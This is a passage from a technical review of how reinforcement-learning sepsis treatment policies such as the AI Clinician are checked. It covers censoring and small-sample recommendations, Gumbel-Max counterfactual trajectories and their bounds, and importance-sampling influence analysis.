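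Even on average, simulated stays in Choudhary and colleagues' benchmark are shorter than real ones, lasting 9.22 steps under the clinicians' estimated policy compared with 13.27 in the records. Censoring may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also changed which treatments and states the model includes. The simulated survival rate is 78%, almost the same as the real 77%, so anyone who checked only survival would have thought the model fitted well.

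### Six patients who all survived

The policy's advice for the surgical patient came from very little data. The training records contain six patients in her state who received the recommended doses, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died:

| Treatment | Patients | Survived | Survival rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the policy | 6 | 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
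| Most common in practice | 161 | 148 | 92% | 87% to 96% |

These figures are compatible with the recommended treatment being better, equally good or much worse. If the treatment made no difference and every patient had a 92% chance of survival, all six would still survive about 60% of the time.

Choosing the treatment with the best record makes this worse. Suppose a state has five rarely used treatments, each given to six patients, and each patient has the same 92% chance of survival as under common practice. There is a 99% chance that all six patients survive on at least one of the treatments, and an algorithm that ignores sample size will choose that treatment. The AI Clinician compares Q-values, not raw survival rates, but its Q-value for the recommended treatment still relies on the same six patients for the first step.

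Ji and colleagues next looked at the 100 states where clinicians had used the policy's recommendation least. On average, 6.4 records per state supported the recommended action, compared with 154.5 for the most common action. These states account for 26.2% of the transitions in the training data, so the problem affects a large part of the policy. In 99 of the 100 states, the clinicians' most common choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states. In 49 states, the recommended dose was in the upper half of the non-zero doses that clinicians used.

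This apparently strong preference for vasopressors may be largely noise. Of the 25 possible actions, 20 include a vasopressor and 10 include a large dose. Picking actions at random would give 80 states with a vasopressor and 40 with a large dose, not far from the actual 87 and 49. This comparison is rough because the five-record minimum rules out some actions. The similarity to random choice fits the explanation Ji and colleagues favour, that rarely used treatments can rank highest by luck when samples are small.

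Choudhary and colleagues raised their minimum from 5 records to 20, which would exclude the surgical patient's recommended treatment. A higher minimum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 20 patients receive a treatment with a true survival rate of 92%, there is still about a 19% chance that all of them survive.

### Leaving intensive care on vasopressors

The simulated discharges of the surgical patient raised the last suspicion. Among rollouts that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of the corresponding training trajectories. For large doses, the figures were 31.2% and 2.6%.

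Ji and colleagues suspected that censoring was partly responsible, because some patients are still on vasopressors when their records stop. They checked the 1,714 training trajectories that reached the limit and belonged to patients who survived. Of these, 10.3% ended on a vasopressor, about twice the overall rate but far below 52.8%.

Some of the difference must come from the policy itself. The training trajectories show what clinicians did, while these rollouts follow the learned policy, which gives vasopressors in many states where clinicians rarely do. Even a perfect patient model would therefore show more people on vasopressors at every stage, including the last. Rollouts under the behaviour policy, which Ji and colleagues had used to study length of stay, would have separated the policy's effect from the model's errors. The result shows that the policy and the model together produce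 discharges that clinicians would find implausible, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Another possible cause is the 4-hour time step. The data record only the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step would appear to have left while still taking it. Long steps may also explain the missing blood-pressure response, because a drug that works within half an hour has had much of its effect before the step ends.

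Later research makes this explanation more credible. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies it reviewed had regrouped their data into regular time intervals. The paper also examined real records in which a glucose reading came before a change in insulin. When both fell into the same interval, grouping could make the reading look like a result of the change it had prompted. This happened in over 70% of the pairs.

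Frost and colleagues then trained policies on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. When the data were grouped into 4-hour intervals, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Off-policy evaluation on data grouped into intervals did not reveal this, because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. They warn that their simulation may exaggerate the harm, since it has fewer variables than a hospital record and spaces decisions at random.

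The evidence on step length in sepsis is less clear. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the Boston data. Policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps did best overall, provided that training used a fixed estimate of the behaviour policy. But when Sun and Tang evaluated those policies on 4-hour data, the estimated values ranged only from 94.4 to 94.9, compared with 94.1 for the clinicians, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. These estimates are too imprecise to help much in choosing a step length.

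### How much can two charts show?

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their two charts do not prove that anything is fundamentally wrong with the model. The counts across the dataset are much stronger evidence. One author, Sanjat Kanjilal, is a physician, but the study does not report whether independent clinicians would have read the charts the same way.

The study also examined only one rebuilt model. Another training run might recommend different doses for the surgical patient. The censoring fault is less likely to depend on the run, because it comes from the preprocessing. Ji and colleagues did not correct the preprocessing and retrain the policy, so it is unknown how many of the strange recommendations would have disappeared.

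They also did not read any randomly chosen charts for comparison, so the study cannot show that surprising cases reveal more than ordinary ones. Two of the flaws were so widespread that a random sample would probably have included both. Since 26.2% of the training transitions come from the 100 states with the rarest recommendations, a random sample of ten transitions would include at least one from those states 95% of the time. Five random rollouts ending in discharge and survival would include at least one patient leaving on a vasopressor 98% of the time. A reviewer would still have to notice the problem, which may be easier in an extreme case.

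Ji and colleagues suggest that inspection can also build trust in a model that simulates patients accurately. This seems less convincing than using inspection to find faults. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that the plausibility of an after-the-fact explanation is not evidence that it reflects real causes. The same applies to a believable rollout, because a simulated patient can recover at a realistic pace under a treatment that would do nothing for a real one.

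### What happened to the method afterwards

No published study seems to have repeated the whole procedure on another treatment policy. One reason may be that most of the studies Frost and colleagues reviewed use model-free methods, which learn the value of each action without a transition model. The rule for aggressive treatment would still work with these methods, since selecting cases requires only the policy and an estimate of how often clinicians took each action, but the rule for surprising outcomes would require someone to build a simulator first.

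Researchers who have simulators often use them to produce an average score. *ClinSDT* (2026) scores several sepsis policies by rolling out each one in its own forecasting model, and cautions that a favourable score does not show that patients improved. An optimistic forecasting model could raise its policy's score, just as the AI Clinician's transition model made survival look quick and easy. *Medical world models* (2026) argues that clinical plausibility should constrain any policy derived from a learned simulator.

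Other work makes individual cases easier to examine. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the AI Clinician Explorer, a tool that displays past patients' trajectories and the model's recommendations. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* plots differences in Q-value over time for a patient on a ventilator, so that a sudden change can prompt a doctor to look again. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* presents a policy intended to be simple enough for clinicians to inspect, which could reduce the number of charts they need to read.

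Some studies still end trajectories in the way that misled the AI Clinician's model. Sun and Tang give the full reward if a patient is alive at discharge or after 80 hours, whichever comes first. The man with lung cancer would apparently count as a success. Their policies use the patient's whole history, so they may be able to learn how long a stay has lasted, which the AI Clinician could not. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, give the final reward after 8 days if the patient is still in hospital, and at least 24% of the stays in their data lasted longer than 8 days.

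Lee and colleagues did much more to avoid advice based on a handful of patients. Their policy decides each day whether to give a diuretic, and it defers to clinicians in 36 of its 60 states, where the choice seems to make little difference. It goes against the majority of clinicians in only two states, where it always recommends the drug. Clinicians in those states gave it on 1,022 of 2,940 patient-days in the test data, so the recommendation rests on far more than six records. Lee and colleagues compared average readings to understand the disagreement. Patients in the two states were older and had mild kidney impairment, which might explain why doctors withheld the drug, but they also had signs of excess fluid, which a diuretic could relieve. The notes might show which of these the doctors had in mind.

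Ji and colleagues also suggest a more direct remedy, which is to keep the policy close to existing practice during training. In *Black Box to Bedside*, this constraint raised a sepsis policy's agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906 without lowering its estimated value, so most of the original departures had brought no measurable benefit. The constraint also removes many of the cases that the first selection rule would find. It does not correct censoring or a missing diagnosis, and a policy that rarely makes surprising recommendations can still come with predictions that are far too optimistic. Comparing such a policy's predicted outcomes with patients' actual outcomes is likely to reveal more than looking for rare doses.

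## Can a model of what would have happened pick the disagreements that matter?

If a patient died in hospital but survives in a rollout of the learned policy, the policy might have saved them, or they might just have been unlucky the first time. Oberst and Sontag's method tries to tell these apart by keeping the patient's luck the same and changing only the treatment. Experts then review the cases where, according to the model, the different treatment would have changed the outcome.

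### Keeping the patient's luck the same

In their conference slides, Oberst and Sontag describe a patient who gets antibiotics for an infection, reacts badly to the drug, and ends up on a ventilator. The learned policy would also have started with antibiotics. In a rollout, the antibiotics might clear the infection, making the policy look better than the doctors even though both made the same decision. A *counterfactual trajectory* includes the drug reaction, because this patient did react to that drug. It differs from what happened only afterwards, when the policy does nothing about the reaction and the model predicts a recovery. Someone who has read the chart can judge whether that recovery is believable.

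The method needs a way to separate chance from treatment. A *structural causal model* does this by writing the next state as

s′ = f(s, a, u)

where s and a are the state and action, and u stands for all the chance factors at that step. The function f is called the mechanism. Once s, a and u are known, nothing is left to chance. To find out what would have happened under another action, the computer

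1. infers which values of u could have produced the recorded next state,
2. replaces the clinician's action with the policy's,
3. applies f again with those values of u.

It repeats this for each step of the stay. Several values of u usually fit the record, so one patient can have several counterfactual trajectories. They all match the record exactly until the policy first disagrees with the clinician.

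Suppose 80 of 100 patients survived under their doctors' treatment, and 90 would survive under the policy's. With one rollout per patient, about 18 of the 20 who died would survive and about 8 of the 80 who lived would die, so 26 outcomes would change for a net gain of ten lives. If the policy's treatment never kills anyone whom the doctors' treatment would have saved, counterfactual trajectories would change only about ten outcomes, all among the 20 deaths. The other 16 changes in the rollouts are noise, and reviewing them would waste experts' time.

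### Dividing an average among patients

Oberst and Sontag prove that the policy's estimated advantage over existing practice is the average of these individual differences:

E[R under the policy] − E[R under practice] = average over recorded cases of (E[R(τ′)] − R(τ))

Here τ is a recorded trajectory, R is its total reward, and τ′ is its counterfactual version. The expectation on the right is over the values of u that fit the record. The result is stated for patients with the same first observation, but it also holds for the whole group.

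The proof assumes that the chance factors have the same distribution whichever policy is used. Inferring them from each recorded case and averaging over all the cases recovers that distribution, so the counterfactual trajectories as a group match ordinary rollouts. In the example above, both methods give a net gain of ten lives.

Counterfactuals therefore add nothing to the estimate of the average, but they turn it into claims about particular patients, which an expert can check against the notes. If the model is wrong, these claims can be just as wrong. *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (Oberst, 2019), a master's thesis, applies the method to the AI Clinician and real hospital records. It describes counterfactual trajectories as a model's "implicit belief" about what would have happened.

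### Why the data cannot identify the mechanism

Different mechanisms can fit the same data perfectly and still imply different outcomes for individual patients. Oberst and Sontag show this with an example that has four possible next states. Their probabilities are p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) under the recorded action and p′ = (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) under the policy's action. The patient ended up in state 2.

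A simple mechanism lays the four outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, then draws a random point u on the line and returns the outcome found there. With the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 runs from 0.25 to 0.5 under the recorded action. The patient had outcome 2, so u must lie in that range. Under the policy's action, outcome 1 has no length, outcome 2 runs from 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.5, so the same u means the patient would certainly have had outcome 3.

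The result changes if the outcomes are put in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Outcome 2 still occupies the same stretch under the recorded action, but under the policy's action the stretch from 0.25 to 0.75 now belongs to outcome 4. The same patient would certainly have ended up in state 4.

Both orders reproduce p and p′ exactly, so no amount of data could show which is right. Even a randomised trial wouldn't help, because each patient receives only one of the treatments and the trial can compare only groups.

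The first answer does seem odd, though. The policy's action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so it is strange that switching to that action would turn a 2 into a 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that rules this out, which they call *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i happened, the counterfactual outcome cannot be a different outcome j whenever

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

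The ratios for outcomes 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. Since outcome 2 happened, stability excludes 1 and 3 and leaves 2 and 4. When the only outcomes are survival and death, stability means that a treatment with a better survival rate never kills a patient who would have survived the other treatment. This assumption reduced 26 changed outcomes to 10 in the earlier example.

### The Gumbel-Max mechanism

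Stability narrows the choice of mechanism but doesn't provide one, so Oberst and Sontag use a known method for drawing random outcomes, the Gumbel-Max trick. The next state is the j with the highest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Each uⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and gⱼ is then said to have a Gumbel distribution. This rule selects each state with exactly its probability pⱼ. To draw a counterfactual next state, the computer

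1. draws a gⱼ for every possible next state, and starts again if the recorded state does not have the highest total,
2. keeps the gⱼ and replaces each log pⱼ with log p′ⱼ,
3. picks the state that now has the highest total.

In the four-outcome example, the first step succeeds about one time in four. A faster version draws the winning total first, then draws the others from distributions cut off at that value.

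The mechanism satisfies stability because the gⱼ stay the same, so another state can overtake the recorded one only if its probability has risen relative to the recorded state's. In the example, it gives a 77% chance that the patient would have ended up in state 2 again and a 23% chance of state 4. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 is also consistent with stability here, but it gave state 4 every time. Stability rules out state 3, but the 23% comes entirely from the choice of Gumbel-Max.

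### A simulated hospital with a hidden variable

Oberst and Sontag tested the method in a sepsis simulator, where they could run the learned policy and measure its true performance. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and doctors can give antibiotics, vasopressors or mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. Death scores −1, discharge scores +1, and reaching 20 steps without either scores 0. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

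The simulated doctors followed the best policy for the simulator, except that they took a random alternative action 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 trajectories, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and trained a policy on what was left. They expected this policy to do worse than the doctors because it was trained on so little data and without two of the variables.

Off-policy evaluation rated the policy above the doctors anyway. Oberst and Sontag also repeated the experiment 100 times with new data, once with the two variables hidden and once with everything visible. These are the average rewards:

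| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | All variables visible |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, actual | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Policy, estimated by importance weighting on the training records | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Policy, estimated by importance weighting on new records | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Policy, estimated by rollouts in the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Policy, actual | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The importance-weighting estimates varied widely between repeats. With the variables hidden, 95% of the estimates on the training records fell between −0.42 and 0.99. The rollout estimates varied less but were further from the truth. In the original experiment, the average over counterfactual trajectories was about as optimistic as the average over rollouts, as the decomposition implies.

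To choose cases for review, Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual trajectories for each patient and took the most common outcome. They sorted the 1,000 patients into a nine-cell table by actual and counterfactual outcome (death, discharge or neither). About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have been discharged under the policy.

They examined one of these patients. The policy departed from the doctors' decisions at step 2, and in all five counterfactual trajectories it stopped treatment and the patient was discharged early. But the patient's full record showed dangerously low glucose at several points. The model had learned that patients usually go home when treatment stops and the other three vital signs are normal. Low glucose was rare, and the model could not recognise the patients who had it, so the policy learned to stop treatment in patients who still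 needed it.

The chart exposed a real flaw, but the table shows that fixing it by adding glucose and diabetes to the model would have helped very little, and the policy would still have been dangerous. With all the variables visible, the policy's actual reward rose only from −0.27 to −0.19, still far below the doctors' 0.31. The number of possible states also rose from 144 to 1,440, which left much less data for each. Oberst and Sontag say that they cannot separate the effects of missing variables and small samples.

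The experiment shows that the method can find a flaw, but not how efficiently it does so. Oberst and Sontag had hidden the glucose readings, so they knew where to look. They did not compare their chosen cases with random ones or with cases chosen by ordinary rollouts, which might have shown the same early discharges. The 10% cell also holds about 100 patients, so a hospital that could review only 40 charts would need another rule for choosing among them. Ranking them by the difference in predicted reward would not help much, since every patient in the cell died and was predicted to be discharged under the AI policy. A random sample from the cell would at least show how common each problem was there.

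Five draws per patient is also a small number. Even if all five end in discharge, the model's true probability of discharge could be as low as 48%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Oberst and Sontag used five only for illustration, and drawing more takes only computing time.

### Which cell should reviewers read?

In this experiment, patients who went home but were predicted to die under the AI policy would have been a poor guide to whether the policy was harmful, although they are the obvious cases to review. The model did not capture the danger of stopping treatment for patients with low glucose, so it could not predict their deaths. The flaw appeared instead as implausibly good predicted outcomes.

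Some of the harm would not have shown up in either cell. Consider a diabetic patient whose doctors waited for glucose to recover before stopping treatment, and who then went home. The policy might have stopped treatment too early and killed this patient, but the model would predict discharge under both decisions, so the patient would be classed as "no change". A review that covers only changed outcomes would miss this case, so some of its budget should go to patients whose predicted outcome is the same.

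The stability assumption can also hide harm. If each stay involved a single decision and ended in survival or death, the assumption would rule out harm to any survivor whenever the model gave the policy's action the better survival rate. A policy trained to maximise survival in that model would always pick such actions, so the "would have died" cell would be empty by assumption, even if the treatment really saved 20 patients and killed 10 others. The model can predict more harm in longer stays with many states, but the assumption still biases the results in the policy's favour.

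In other cases, stability allows harm that is known to be impossible. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a treatment that changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes any patient's outcome worse. For an untreated patient whose outcome was "better", stability still permits a "bad" outcome under treatment, because the chance of "better" fell while the chance of "bad" stayed the same. Gumbel-Max gives that outcome a probability of about 6%. Haugh and Singal conclude that stability needs to be supplemented with knowledge of the field.

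### Does a wrong mechanism matter if experts read the charts?

The simplest defence of Gumbel-Max is that it only chooses which cases experts review. If an expert finds that a policy stops treatment despite low glucose, the problem is real whichever mechanism selected the chart. A bad mechanism wastes some of the reviewers' time, as does any other imperfect way of searching.

This defence works for finding flaws as long as nobody treats the counterfactuals as evidence. It does not justify reporting that the policy "would have saved 10% of patients", or counting how many it would have harmed. Reviewers may also find it hard to ignore a plot of a patient recovering, so it may be better to ask what they think of the policy's decision before showing them the predicted result.

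Another defence is that Gumbel-Max is the right mechanism. Oberst and Sontag didn't know of any other mechanism that satisfied stability and could reproduce every set of probabilities, but they left open whether one existed. Haugh and Singal showed that one does. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) accepts this but shows that Gumbel-Max is the only choice under an extra assumption from the theory of decision-making, which is that each option gets a score plus random noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. That may be a natural description of how a language model chooses its next word, since programs often draw words this way. It is less clear why a patient's blood pressure would be determined this way.

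### When a counterfactual becomes an ordinary rollout

The longer a counterfactual trajectory runs, the less it may reflect the patient. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a recorded step gives information only about next states that the patient could have reached at that step. If the counterfactual patient is in a state from which none of those next states is possible, Gumbel-Max uses the model's ordinary probabilities. From then on, the counterfactual may be only a rollout of the model, though the record can influence it again later.

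Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the search for better treatment to trajectories that the record still influences at least once within a set number of steps. They tested this on two 10-step stays in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. For a patient who had neither died nor gone home, a limit of three steps still allowed the best result. For a patient who died, a better outcome required a much looser limit, because survival depended on the first few treatments and changing those treatments led far from the record.

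That is awkward for choosing cases, because reviewers most want to see patients who died but would have lived. Two stays are too few to show how often this happens, but the software could easily report, for each selected patient, at how many steps the record still influenced the counterfactual. If it did so at only the first two of 20 steps, the claim that this patient would have lived is mostly about an average patient.

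### Calculating bounds over all the mechanisms

Researchers can calculate the highest and lowest answers that any mechanism consistent with the model would give, instead of choosing one mechanism. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) provides a general way to do this by optimisation, but the problem grows extremely fast with the number of states and actions. Each mechanism is a set of probabilities for the different ways to assign a next state to every combination of state and action. With only four states and two actions, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such assignments.

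Haugh and Singal solved such a problem for breast cancer. They asked how likely it is that a woman who died would have survived if her insurer had not refused to pay for screening. The full problem could have had more than 10⁴¹ variables, but removing impossible transitions cut this to 16,124. The longest cases, with ten time periods, took about two hours each to solve.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found formulas that make the optimisation unnecessary. Suppose that the recorded outcome had probability p, and that some outcome of interest has probability p′ under the policy's action. Without further assumptions, the chance that the patient would have had that outcome lies between

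max(0, (p′ − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, p′ / p)

In the earlier example, 20% of patients died under their doctors' treatment and 90% would survive under the policy's. For a patient who died, p is 0.2 and p′ is 0.9, so the chance of survival under the policy is between 50% and 100%. Out of 100 patients, the policy would therefore have saved between 10 and 20 of the 20 who died. If it had saved all 20, 10 of the 80 survivors would have died under it, because the net gain is always 10 lives.

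Bounds like these are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the outcome that happened must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it would ordinarily be under the new action, and any outcome that could have happened but didn't must be no more likely than it would ordinarily be. Gumbel-Max can violate this assumption. In one small example from the paper, it raises the probability of an outcome that didn't happen from 0.60 to 0.65.

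For the patient who ended up in state 2 in the four-outcome example, the possible answers are:

| Assumption | Would have been in state 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Stability | 0–100% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 50–100% | 0% | 0–50% |
| Gumbel-Max | 77% | 0% | 23% |

The bounds are sometimes narrower. In the sepsis simulator, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds for a single transition was 0.14, with or without the two assumptions. In a grid-navigation task where moves often went wrong, it was 0.55 with both assumptions and 0.65 with neither. The uncertainty from each transition accumulates over a long stay.

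Lally and colleagues also show that a mechanism can be right on average but unreliable for individual cases. On the same grid task, the average return from Gumbel-Max was close to the true one. They then took 100 recorded trajectories from each simulator, used both methods to work out what should have been done in each case, and scored the results under the least favourable mechanism. In the sepsis simulator, the actions chosen with bounds scored 1,660 on average, and those chosen with Gumbel-Max scored −85. The comparison favours the bounds because that method was designed to maximise this score, but it shows how much the advice for an individual case can depend on an assumption nobody can test.

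These studies mostly look for the best possible actions in each case, but a reviewer wants to know about one particular policy. The same calculation works with the policy's actions held fixed, and would give a range of predicted rewards for each patient. A reviewer could start with patients whose lowest prediction is still much better than what happened. The model predicts an improvement for these patients under every mechanism, so if the chart shows that the prediction is absurd, the model or the data is wrong.

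Bounds do not protect against missing variables, because the formulas assume that no hidden factors affect both treatment and outcome. Suppose a model without glucose gives a 95% chance of discharge when treatment stops, and the recorded outcome had a 30% chance. The bounds on discharge are then 83% to 100%, which is narrow, but they could be completely wrong for a patient with low glucose. Narrow bounds are therefore a reason to read the chart rather than to trust the prediction.

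### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The formulas also treat the model's probabilities as exact. If a model estimates survival only from the surgical patient's six predecessors, who all survived, it gives the recommended treatment a 100% survival rate. Every mechanism then implies that any patient who died after the common treatment would have lived with the recommended one.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and calculates bounds over all the probabilities and mechanisms that remain possible. For the six survivors, the interval starts at 54%. If we treat the stay as a single step, the chance that a patient who died after the common treatment would have lived is now anywhere from 0% to 100%.

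The 2026 paper also measures how much data the method needs. In a grid task where the true value of a policy was 333, the average bounds were 249 to 387 when the probabilities were known exactly. When the researchers estimated the probabilities from 10,000 trajectories, the bounds widened to 183 to 398, and even with a million trajectories they were slightly wider than the exact bounds. The rebuilt AI Clinician has far more probabilities to estimate and only about 20,000 admissions to estimate them from, so its bounds would probably be very wide for many patients, especially those for whom the policy recommends a rarely used treatment.

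Lally and colleagues also look for the smallest number of changed actions that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen level, whatever the true probabilities and mechanism. This could save reviewers time within each chart. In one grid trajectory that ended in a fire, changing one move avoided the fire in most counterfactual paths, and changing two let more than 60% of paths reach the goal. Gumbel-Max often underestimated the number of changes needed.

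As published, this procedure may pick changes that the learned policy would never recommend. Restricting the search to the policy's own recommendations could show which disagreements in a patient's stay account for the predicted improvement. An expert reviewing a 20-step stay with a dozen disagreements could then start with the one or two that the prediction depends on.

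## Which recorded cases support the claim that the policy is better?

A policy's estimated advantage can depend on the few patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends. Choosing charts where the doctor and the policy disagreed leaves those patients out. To check the estimate, reviewers have to find the cases that affect it most and judge whether they should have that much influence.

### How much each case counts

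The usual method of off-policy evaluation is importance sampling, which gives each trajectory an *importance weight*:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(aₙ | sₙ) / μ(aₙ | sₙ)]

Each step has one factor, which is the learned policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it. If the learned policy would always take an action that clinicians took half of the time, the factor is 2. If clinicians took it 1% of the time, the factor is 100. If the learned policy would never take it, the factor is zero, which makes the product of all the factors zero.

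When a policy always picks the same action in a given state, any trajectory with a disagreement has zero weight in the estimate, even if the disagreement comes at the last of 20 steps. Most trajectories contain at least one disagreement. A reviewer who reads only disagreements therefore sees none of the patients who contribute to the estimate.

Suppose there are five patients. Patient 1's treatment had three steps, and at each one the doctor chose what the policy recommends, which only half of doctors would have chosen. Patients 2 and 3 received the treatment that the policy recommends and that every doctor would have given. The doctors of patients 4 and 5 departed from the policy at some point.

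| Patient | Weight | Survived | Estimate without this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | Yes | 0.80 |

Basic importance sampling multiplies each outcome by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the number of patients. Here that gives 8/5, a survival rate of 160%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. Three of the five patients survived (0.6), so the policy appears to be much better than the doctors, but without patient 1 the estimate is zero.

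Impossible results like 160% also occur with real data. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their sepsis policy in 2018, the basic estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted estimates always stay within that range and so look more sensible, but the researchers warn that when the basic estimates vary this much, it is a reason to distrust the weighted ones too. They recommend always examining the distribution of the weights.

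One way to summarise that distribution is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the five patients this is 100/66, or about 1.5, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 1.5 equally weighted patients. Gottesman and colleagues use the same term for the number of patients with a weight above zero, which would be 3 here. The formula never gives more than that number, so the average of 25 that they found is an upper limit on the average the formula would give. Even with equal weights, 25 patients with an 80% survival rate would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in each direction.

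*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for 44,894 stroke patients, or 0.21%, and cites a rule of thumb that it should be at least 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. If the behaviour policy is accurate and the learned policy was trained on other patients, weights average 1, so a weight of x or more occurs on average at most once in x trajectories. The chance of a weight that large among 44,894 patients would then be less than one in 20 billion, so the estimated behaviour policy was almost certainly badly wrong for that patient.

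Patients get large weights when their doctors did something unusual that the policy also recommends. The most useful question for reviewers of these charts is why the doctor did it. If the reason affected the patient's chances and is missing from the state, such as a judgement that the patient was already recovering, the outcome is weak evidence of what the treatment would do for others.

Some forms of evaluation give weight to disagreements. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several actions a chance in each state. This helps less if the policy still strongly prefers one action. Suppose it takes its first choice 99% of the time and divides the other 1% equally among 24 actions. If clinicians took the recorded action 25% of the time, the weight is multiplied by 3.96 when that action is the policy's first choice and by 0.0017 when it is not. Per-decision importance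 sampling also counts rewards received before the first disagreement, but this makes no difference if the only reward is for survival at the end. Doubly robust methods use a model to predict every patient's outcome, then correct the predictions with weighted records. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out, these methods still depend on the effective sample size.

### Removing one case at a time

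Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, proposed showing experts the records that change the estimate most when removed. They define the *influence* of record j as

Iⱼ = (estimate without j) − (estimate with all records)

For weighted importance sampling, where each record is a trajectory, this equals

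Iⱼ = wⱼ / (W − wⱼ) × (v − Rⱼ)

where W is the total weight, v is the estimate and Rⱼ is the trajectory's reward. For patient 1 it is 8/2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.8. A trajectory has high influence if it carries much of the weight and its outcome differs from the estimate.

Most of the paper uses fitted Q-evaluation, which works with single steps instead of whole trajectories. In the version Gottesman and colleagues tested, the value of an action in a state is an average over recorded steps with the same action and similar readings. Each of those steps contributes its own reward plus the estimated value of following the policy from the next state. The method can join steps from different patients, so a disagreement doesn't exclude the rest of a patient's stay. Removing a step changes every average that includes it, then every average that depends on those. They derived formulas for the exact effect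 of removing a step, without repeating the whole evaluation for each one.

The researchers divide the size of each step's influence on the estimate by the size of the estimate, and flag any step where the result is above 5%. An expert then judges whether the recorded treatment would be likely to lead from that state to the recorded next state. If the expert rejects a step, the researchers can declare the estimate unreliable, remove the step and recalculate, or restrict the result to patients whose estimates don't depend on that step.

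Some problems don't need expert review. If an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy recommends next, the records cannot support an estimate, but they show what data is missing. Often a whole run of steps is influential because it leads to one unusual outcome, and the expert needs to see only one step from the run.

A weakness of the 5% threshold is that it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Removing patient 2 raises the estimated survival rate from 0.8 to 0.89, a change of 11%. On the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100, the same removal raises the estimate from 60 to 78, a change of 30%. A better test would compare a case's influence with the policy's estimated advantage over existing practice, and flag any case whose removal would eliminate most of that advantage.

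### What the experts saw and found

Gottesman and colleagues first used a cancer simulator, where they knew the right answer. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then none for another 15. The simulated doctors followed it but took a random action 30% of the time. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With less data, the error was 38%, and the method flagged an influential run that ended in a state with no matching records.

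In two further examples, the flagged steps needed judgement. In one, they followed the normal course of the disease and the error was 8%, while in the other they came from extreme outliers and the error was 23%. Gottesman and colleagues say a clinician would accept the first set and reject the second, but they didn't test this with clinicians. They report only one example of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method gives the right warning.

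Which trajectories are most influential also depends on the estimator. Three kinds of importance sampling, applied to the same simulated data, each gave a different set of five most influential trajectories. Reviewers therefore need to use the same estimator that was used to support the claim they are checking.

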